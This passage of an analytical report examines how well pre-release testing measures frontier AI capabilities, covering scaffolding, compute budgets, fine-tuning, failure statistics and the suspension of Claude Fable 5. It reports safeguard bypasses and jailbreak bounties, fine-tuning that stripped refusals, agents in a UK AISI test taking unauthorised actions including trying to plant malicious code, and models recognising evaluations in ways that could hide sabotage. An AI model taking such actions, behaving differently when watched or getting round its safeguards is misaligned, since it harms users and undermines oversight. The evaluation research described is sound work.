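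Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining enhancements improves performance much less than multiplying their separate gains would suggest, though they had too little data to check. In one of their examples, the developers of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, added six techniques to a model one after another, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques produced nearly all of the increase, while three of the others each lowered the success rate slightly.

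These gains generally arrived within a year or two. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and researchers published a version that could browse the web in 2021 and one trained to follow instructions in 2022. Developers now train their models to use tools and follow instructions before release, so an outsider can't add the same improvements again. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to what people will add to a model released today.

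### Better scaffolds

A large and often-quoted gain from scaffolding comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved about 33% of them with a simple scaffold that provided two command lines and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%.

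That scaffold appeared in 2024, at most about six months after Anthropic first released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better organization of the same work explains only part of the 29 points, because the best scaffolds typically also use more computation on each problem and prompts written for the benchmark, with separate instructions for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Anthropic upgraded the model in October 2024 without changing its name, so the two scores may come from different versions.

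Starace's comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, controlled for more of these differences. The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 came from the harder of two levels, where the model scored 56% with a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Those scores exclude runs that crashed because of a technical fault. Counting the crashed runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

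The choice of scaffold also affected some models more than others. On the same level, it changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 17 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. A better scaffold doesn't necessarily cost more to run. A correct answer cost between $0.23 and $1.20, depending on the model and scaffold, and the cheapest combination was also the most accurate.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fit that prediction on the easier level, where the difference between scaffolds was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. They did not fit it on the harder level, where the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. Scaffolds may therefore still help strong models with hard tasks, even when those models need little help with easy ones.

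The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of elaborate scaffolds, for two reasons. First, all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a scaffold that made them plan may have replaced planning they would normally do themselves. Second, the simple loop had different tools from the two elaborate scaffolds. Those two had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so Starace's results can't show how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the division of work.

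### Puzzles, contests and a harness that took two days

The fastest documented gain came on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Two days later, a small company called Poetiq announced preliminary results for a harness built on it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, later verified a score of 54%.

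Google's own slower reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45%, 9 points below Poetiq's system. It cost $77.16 a puzzle, while Poetiq's system cost $30.57, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Outsiders were therefore able to beat the developer's best configuration almost immediately, at less than half the price. The 9-point difference doesn't measure how much the harness added, because Deep Think already includes Google's own efforts to get more out of the model.

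Poetiq then applied its system to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reported a score of 75%, compared with 60% for the average human test-taker. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* notes that GPT-5.2 had no special training for this and that the score was not yet from the official test. It also quotes an observer who doubted that the method would work outside such puzzles. The doubt is reasonable because a proposed rule can be checked quickly against a puzzle's examples, and few practical tasks can be checked that quickly.

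ARC Prize also runs a public contest, which shows how much effort a crowd can put into one benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that the best one scored 24%. Contestants built their own systems rather than improving the same commercial model, so there is no common starting score to subtract from the 24% to get an elicitation gap. But the contest did spread a method, the refinement loop, which Chollet and colleagues describe as the year's main theme. In this loop, a system writes a candidate program for a puzzle and then repeatedly improves it.

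New models can overtake such harnesses quickly. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think far outperformed two well-known public harnesses built on earlier models. Evaluators have also started to include outside harnesses in their tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes running the model both normally and in an outside group's harness that let it write and run code.

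### Larger computing budgets

A user who can pay for longer runs can get better results from a model on the day it is released. UK AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured this effect on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each model far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory, and let the model submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the highest that published tests typically use.

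| Benchmark | Subject | Typical highest budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
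| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software results depend heavily on the starting token budget. Success on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Published software tests already allow up to 7 or 16 million tokens, so their scores already include most of that gain. A reviewer who stopped at 1 million would have missed a large gain that others could find after release.

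The mathematics figure is less certain than it looks because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, making each worth more than 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. It was 8.3 points without that feedback, which someone asking a real research question couldn't give because they wouldn't have an answer key.

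An attacker often does get that kind of feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. This makes the hacking results more realistic in one respect, and they also show the clearest gains. All ten models tested on the study's 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI also used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps, while the oldest model seemed unable to get much further however long it ran.

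AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing budget doubled, the models' scores rose by about the same number of points, with no sign of levelling off.

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If that trend continued, a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion tokens. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average, so an attempt of that size might cost roughly $500. A criminal group could pay that for a valuable target, but a tester repeating it ten times on each of 100 tasks would need about $500,000.

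Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. When AISI and Irregular compared models from before November 2025 with models from that month, the newer ones kept making progress long after the older ones had slowed down. AISI has since reported even higher scores for the latest models with budgets above 100 million tokens. At least for hacking, the gap between what a model can do in a test with a small token budget and in an attack with a large one seems to be growing.

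### Fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an expert attacker could make the larger one (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker would have strong technical skills, specialised training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They then fine-tuned the model with OpenAI's best methods, once for biology and once for hacking.

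The biology scores rose substantially, but part of the increase came from training the model to stop refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. That increase mostly shows that the training removed a safeguard, and is little evidence of what the model had learned. Access to a web browser also helped. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training specifically for that task.

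Training on 264 hacking challenges hardly changed the model's hacking scores. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks it achieved nothing without hints, before or after the training. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on another model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. Neither method added more than 4 points.

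Training on hacking may have added little because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and training on hacking didn't fix them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

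OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, a well-funded team tested the model using the developer's own training methods, which is much more demanding than the testing most models get, and found almost no improvement in hacking.

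Fine-tuning has improved open-weight models far more in ordinary programming. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared three fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B with the original. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved in four scaffolds.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
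| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Fine-tuning added 21.5 to 25.2 points in OpenHands, a popular open scaffold. Alibaba released the original model in April 2025 and all three versions existed by August 2026, so the gains took at most 16 months to appear. The original model had more room to improve as a software agent than gpt-oss had after OpenAI's training, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

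The other three columns show that such gains can disappear when a model is used in a different scaffold. SWE-Lego's developers trained it on work done in OpenHands, and in OpenCode it solved fewer than half as many problems as the original model. OpenCode couldn't read the commands SWE-Lego produced, so most attempts failed without one usable action. Nex-N1's developers trained it on more varied data, but it still lost about half its score in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the models ways of planning and acting that suited one scaffold but not the others.

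The fine-tuned models still beat the original in eight of the nine comparisons that used scaffolds other than OpenHands. Users can also choose the scaffold that suits the model, so poor results in others don't lower the highest score they can get from it. But a reviewer who tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

### Strong models that need little scaffolding

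METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether an outside evaluator's plain scaffold understates what a model can do. Sceptics had suggested that it must, because companies put a lot of work into the coding tools they sell. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own scaffolds. It repeated the measurements with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which those companies had optimised for their own models.

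Neither commercial tool did detectably better than METR's own scaffolds. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. In case Claude Code needed longer runs, METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed. Earlier trials with other models hadn't shown major improvements either.

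METR's tests put the two commercial tools at some disadvantage, because companies design them for people who check in on the work and METR ran them unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also considers its adaptations of the tools rough, and thinks small changes could moderately improve the results. It tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex, but doubts that the tuned version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

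METR, however, used whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit each model better, so its baseline wasn't weak. The result shows that a competent evaluator can match the developer's public tools, at least on tasks of this kind, but it's no reason to trust the score of an evaluator who uses whatever scaffold is at hand.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, reached a similar conclusion about machine-learning engineering. In their tests, an AI agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to build the best predictive model it could for a given dataset. Their own agent, Malena, ran as a single long session in which the model could read files and write and run code, with a few extra tools for managing its work.

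They first measured what the different parts of a harness contribute. Letting the model explore the files and run its own code, instead of asking it to write a complete program in one reply, gave by far the largest improvement. Nothing they tried beyond that helped reliably. Four strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to build on gave statistically indistinguishable results. On a smaller set of tasks, one copy of Malena did well enough to win a medal in the original human competitions 55.7% of the time. Three copies working in parallel did so 52.4% of the time, and three copies that could also message one another did so 33.3% of the time.

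Brilliantov and colleagues then compared Malena with four published harnesses, using the same time limit and hardware. Malena did as well or better with every leading model they tried. A weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, scored higher on average in one of the elaborate harnesses, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their explanation is that developers now train strong models to do what the harness used to do for them. They also cite a study by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 successive releases of software-engineering harnesses, which found no statistically significant improvement when the model was held fixed. That study comes closer than the others to showing how updates to the surrounding software affect a single model's performance.

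The evidence suggests that scaffolds make a large difference when the first test left out something basic, and much less once a strong model has those basics. In the studies that found a gap of nearly 30 points, the weaker set-up had a short message limit, or different tools and no reasoning mode. METR, like Brilliantov and colleagues, started from a baseline that let the model run code and work for a long time, and found almost no further gain. The results on GAIA's harder level suggest that this pattern may not hold for every kind of task.

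### Size and timing by type of enhancement

The results support different expectations for each kind of enhancement.

| Enhancement | Large gains | Little or no gain | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools, such as running code | Toolformer's gain, worth more than 20 times the training; the largest effect in Brilliantov and colleagues' study | Toolformer on translation | One to two years in the early 2020s; now usually part of the model at release |
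| More elaborate scaffold | 28 points on GAIA; 29 on SWE-bench Verified | METR's comparison; Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison | Two days for Poetiq's first results; up to about six months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Larger computing budget | About 12 points in mathematics and expert knowledge; continuing gains in hacking | SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench | Release day, for anyone who can pay |
| Fine-tuning | 21.5 to 25.2 points in programming | gpt-oss in hacking | At most 16 months for Qwen3-32B |

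The large gains are probably not typical, because public leaderboards show the best of many attempts and people rarely publish scaffolds that didn't help. The 29-point gain was unusually large and was measured against an unusually plain test, so it would probably be too big a safety margin for most models.

The timings are also less informative than they look. Poetiq needed only two days because it already had a method it could apply to a new model. Most of the studies measured only once, so they can't show whether gains arrive steadily or in sudden jumps. Gains from larger computing budgets are the exception, because they are available from the first day and their size depends on how much computing the original testers chose to use.

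### How little of the evidence concerns dangerous tasks

Most of these studies measured programming, mathematics, puzzles or office work. The direct evidence on hacking comes mainly from AISI's work on computing budgets, which found large gains, and OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which found almost none. Only the gpt-oss study covered biology. It used written questions and did not measure whether a person could do more in a laboratory with the enhanced model than with the original.

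In the forecasting study, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026, models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench probably because people had put far less effort into improving scores on it, which is one reason for caution about small gaps in hacking.

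Some existing hacking tests can no longer show a gain. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got near-perfect scores on AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, so a scaffold that made either model a much better hacker would hardly raise its score.

Scores can also fail to measure an enhancement that makes a new kind of task possible. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which several copies of GPT-4 searched the web, wrote code and controlled laboratory equipment to synthesise several chemicals. A language model on its own can't handle chemicals, so there was no earlier score from which to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

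Public effort is also unlikely to fill the gap in biology. More than a thousand teams could compete openly to solve ARC's puzzles, but no responsible organiser would invite the public to get the best possible weapon design out of a model. Anyone who finds a way to do so has good reason to keep it secret, whether they want to use it or to stop others from using it. The lack of large published gains on the most dangerous tasks is therefore only weak evidence that such gains are small.

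## Whether more days of testing would find more

More days before release help only if testers are short of time, and for some work they clearly are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time-horizon measure. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks, or 10 to 15 working days for one engineer, tuning scaffolds to get good performance from two of the models, and spent less on the others. Most of the documented review windows for outside testers had six weekdays or fewer.

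One engineer with only a week would have to start the tests before the scaffold was ready. Three engineers might finish the tuning in a week, but the work is hard to divide because each change depends on how the model failed after the previous one.

Reviewers don't have to repeat all of this for every model, though. METR's scaffolds later did about as well with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as the developers' commercial coding tools, which suggests that much of the tuning carries over from one model to the next. Extra days of testing matter more when a new model needs a new kind of test.

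### What else limits testers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, includes reports from several outside testers. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said a more confident assessment would require "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

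More testing time alone would not have been enough, because METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks. New tasks are slow to make, partly because someone has to time human experts on them, and they go out of date quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models reach a task four times as long as their current time horizon in 14 months. METR can write new tasks between reviews, so steady funding would do more to relieve this shortage than a longer review window.

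Information from the developer can also shorten testing. Anthropic gave METR a little extra evidence about Mythos 5, which supported METR's impression that the model was roughly on trend. A developer can share such evidence in an afternoon, while outsiders might need weeks to infer the same thing from the model's answers.

Restricted access can make each day of testing less productive. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a bug bounty, a contest that paid outsiders to get past the safeguards. The contestants had no API access, so they couldn't use programs to automate their attacks on a large scale. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. They made 2,000 attempts on Fable 5, and none succeeded. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could return to earlier points, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking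 tasks. Anthropic doesn't consider that a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had defensive uses.

Sometimes testers get no access to a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a UK AISI test in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external hacking evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. A rule that guarantees 20 days of testing doesn't help reviewers who never receive the model, so it would also need to guarantee access.

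Computing budgets also limit what testers can find. AISI noted that higher token limits would probably have improved Mythos 5's results on AISI's simulated networks. Repeating the same runs for another week would not have shown by how much. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode because its cost rose unpredictably in pilot runs. Anthropic has since promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, which could ease this limit more than a later launch date would.

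Technical faults use up days of testing. Starace completed only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, mainly because of a software fault in the connection to one provider's models. The missing runs left half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level incomplete. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that a bug had affected every past run of one of its tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. After the fix, the measured speed-up for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 35-fold to 51-fold. Anthropic had already published results from the faulty test for several models. Reviewers with one week have little time to notice an odd result, find the cause and rerun the test.

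The testers' skill can matter more than the length of the test. One outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques on Fable 5 and got no answers to harmful hacking requests. UK AISI's experts developed their own technique and got the model to answer such requests within a few hours.

A late change to the model or its safeguards can also use up much of the testing window. The testing company Trajectory Labs had found a way to get a model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite an earlier version of the safeguards. Adapting the approach to the launch version took five days of work, which would take up every weekday in a one-week window.

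Extra days of testing help least if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when they had the chance. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage, but they warned that a model might misbehave only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

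To make the test realistic, Souly and colleagues had already studied the requests that Anthropic's coding tool sends and built an imitation of the tool. On ordinary coding tasks, the best of the models could tell imitation sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because many of the dangerous situations they want to test rarely occur in ordinary use. With more days, testers could build better imitations, but the requests in these scenarios would still be unusual.

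### What a clean test rules out

If testers look for a dangerous behaviour and never see it, they can still estimate how common it might be. Suppose the behaviour has probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing it in none of $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. The highest $p$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

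because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero up to about $3/N$.

If testers see no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a popular service with 100 million uses a day could have 30,000 failures a day. A model can therefore pass all 10,000 trials and still have a serious problem after launch.

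Longer testing lowers the upper bound on the failure rate slowly. Reviewers who run 20,000 trials a day for 20 days without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about 750 in 100 million uses. Doubling the testing period halves that to 375. To lower it to one in 100 million, they would need 300 million trials without a failure, which would take 41 years at the same pace. No proposed review window would be long enough, so testers who want to find very rare failures have to search for them deliberately.

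Hacking tests have the opposite problem, because each trial is so long and expensive that testers can run only a few. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at attacking a simulated industrial control system, and three succeeded. Mythos 5 never succeeded. If it also had ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but is only accurate for larger $N$.) Extra days are much more valuable here, because 20 more failures would lower that limit to about 10%. AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether Mythos 5 could attack industrial systems on its own.

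The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and attempts to break safeguards rarely are. By 5 June 2026, contestants in the public part of Anthropic's bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given safeguards similar to Fable 5's. None produced a universal bypass, which would unlock most or all of the blocked hacking tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that an attempt produces one.

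But the attempts took roughly 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each on average. Many must have been small variations on an idea that had just failed. If the contestants had only 500 distinct ideas, the bound would be 3 in 500, which is 200 times weaker. Testers would learn more from bringing in people with different ideas than from giving the same people another month.

### Estimating the chance of something new

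When testers do find failures, the pattern of what they found gives some information about what they missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem during the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows something new is

$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types of failure that testers have seen exactly once, and $N$ is the number of trials. To see why it works, take away one trial at random and ask whether it showed a type of failure that none of the others did. That happens only if it was one of the $n_1$ trials with a failure that appeared once.

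Suppose testers find 12 ways past a model's safeguards in 1,000 attempts, and seven of them appear only once. The chance that the next attempt finds a new way is about 7 in 1,000. If only two ways have appeared just once after 2,000 attempts, the testers are mostly finding the same ways again, and the chance has fallen to about 1 in 1,000.

The public bounty found two bypasses, each of which worked only on a specific task. If each appeared once, the estimate is 2 in 100,000, so another 1,000 hours of similar effort would probably have found about two more. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two findings, and anything from about 0.2 to 7 more would be plausible. Still, it suggests that more testing would have found more narrow bypasses, each taking hundreds of hours to find.

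The estimate covers how often something new will appear, not how bad it will be. Both contestants' bypasses worked on simpler tasks that also had defensive uses. The next one could be equally harmless or help someone attack a hospital. A result of zero doesn't prove that testers have found everything, because many failures may be too rare to have appeared yet.

Testers can also sometimes measure the very small probability of a rare behaviour in a language model without waiting for it to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they asked more questions. They used this trend to forecast the risk of harmful answers, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

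As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions will produce a harmful answer one time in ten. The testers would probably have seen no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, but they could predict that users would soon get one.

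This method could reveal more in a week than simple counting could in a year. To use it, testers need access either to the model's probabilities or to enough computing power to ask each question many times. The forecast also depends on later users asking the same sorts of questions as the testers.

### How quickly discoveries run out

Software engineers have long had to decide how many bugs remain in a program after a period of testing. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazuhiro Okumoto proposed a simple model in which testers find bugs at a rate proportional to the number left. The expected number found by day $t$ is

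$$F(t)=a\left(1-e^{-bt}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the total number the testers could eventually find, and $b$ is the share of the remaining ones they find per day. Discoveries slow down over time because fewer remain.

In a pre-release review, the relevant discoveries are those that would change the developer's decision, for example by leading it to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Suppose a model has two such problems, so $a=2$, and the testers find them at a rate of $b=0.05$ a day. On average, they would have found 0.59 problems after 7 days, 1.55 after 30 and 1.98 after 90. Testers would therefore find almost one more problem on average if the review were extended from 7 days to 30, but less than half of one more if it were extended from 30 to 90.

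These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for reviews of AI models, and the result depends heavily on the testers' speed:

| Share found per day ($b$) | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| 0.50 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Fast testers have found nearly all of the problems after a week, while slow ones have found little more than half after three months. The formula multiplies $b$ by $t$, so doubling the testers' speed has the same effect as doubling the number of days. More staff, better tools or API access could therefore reduce the number of days needed, as long as the work can be divided well.

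Better access could also raise $a$. Testers who can only send prompts will never find a problem that appears after fine-tuning, so their discoveries would level off while that problem remained. A flat curve is evidence only that the testers have found nearly everything they can with their current methods.

Estimating $a$ and $b$ during a short review is very hard. Suppose testers find one serious problem in the first week. That result fits a model with two problems and fast testers as well as it fits one with 20 problems and slow testers. In the first case, they can expect to have found 1.9 problems by day 30 and 2 by day 90. In the second, they can expect 3.9 by day 30 and 9.7 by day 90. The choice between a 30-day and a 90-day review would depend on which case was true, but testers couldn't tell that from the first week.

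### New methods and deliberate attackers

The discovery curve levels off because $a$ is fixed, but the number of findable problems rises when someone invents a new method. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy analysis from a Washington think tank, gives an example. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test of its safeguards in which attackers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without finding a universal bypass. A discovery curve fitted to that result would have predicted that another month of testing would find very little.

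In February, UK AISI developed a stronger automated method for finding bypasses. In April, its testers found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS credits the new method with making such discoveries easier. The January and April results come from different companies' models, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI may explain some of the difference. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to use the method against safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal bypass.

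If an important new method appeared at random about once a year, extending a review by 30 days would give roughly an 8% chance of including it. Testing the model again when the method appears would be much more reliable.

Estimates based on random trials also underestimate the harm deliberate attackers could do. Suppose one request in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would hardly ever send one, but an attacker who learned what those requests had in common could get through every time and share the technique with others.

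Attackers can also keep trying. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to Anthropic, the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help a cyberattacker. Repeated attempts also give the developer a chance to notice the attack, and Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 conversations for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

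Testers can search deliberately too, but an attacker needs only one technique that works, while testers have to find and help fix as many as they can before launch.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 tests these ideas, since outsiders had attacked its safeguards heavily before launch and other outsiders got past them almost immediately afterwards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red teaming in the weeks before launch by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, none of whom had found a universal bypass. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test and that preventing such bypasses completely was probably impossible.

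The model went on sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on Thursday during a White House call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

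On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

The government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited significant progress in the talks. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline.

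Officials described the bypass as a serious threat. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn. Herrera and Nolan report that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials quoted by Politico called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

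Anthropic's account is very different. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models and did not explain the threat. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

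Anthropic also argued that the bypass had not reached anything dangerous. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe, so they blocked many harmless ones as a precaution. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work that was normally blocked only as a precaution.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she may have heard more of its side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The officials' case is harder to check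 because much of it comes from unnamed sources.

The bypass may also have been only one reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Officials had already lost some trust in Anthropic because of how widely it was sharing Mythos. The speed of the withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

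On either account, the surprise was a failed safeguard, not a newly discovered capability. Anthropic had tested the underlying model without safeguards and published the results. The model produced working exploits in 88.4% of trials on one set of Firefox vulnerabilities, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Longer capability tests would therefore not have helped.

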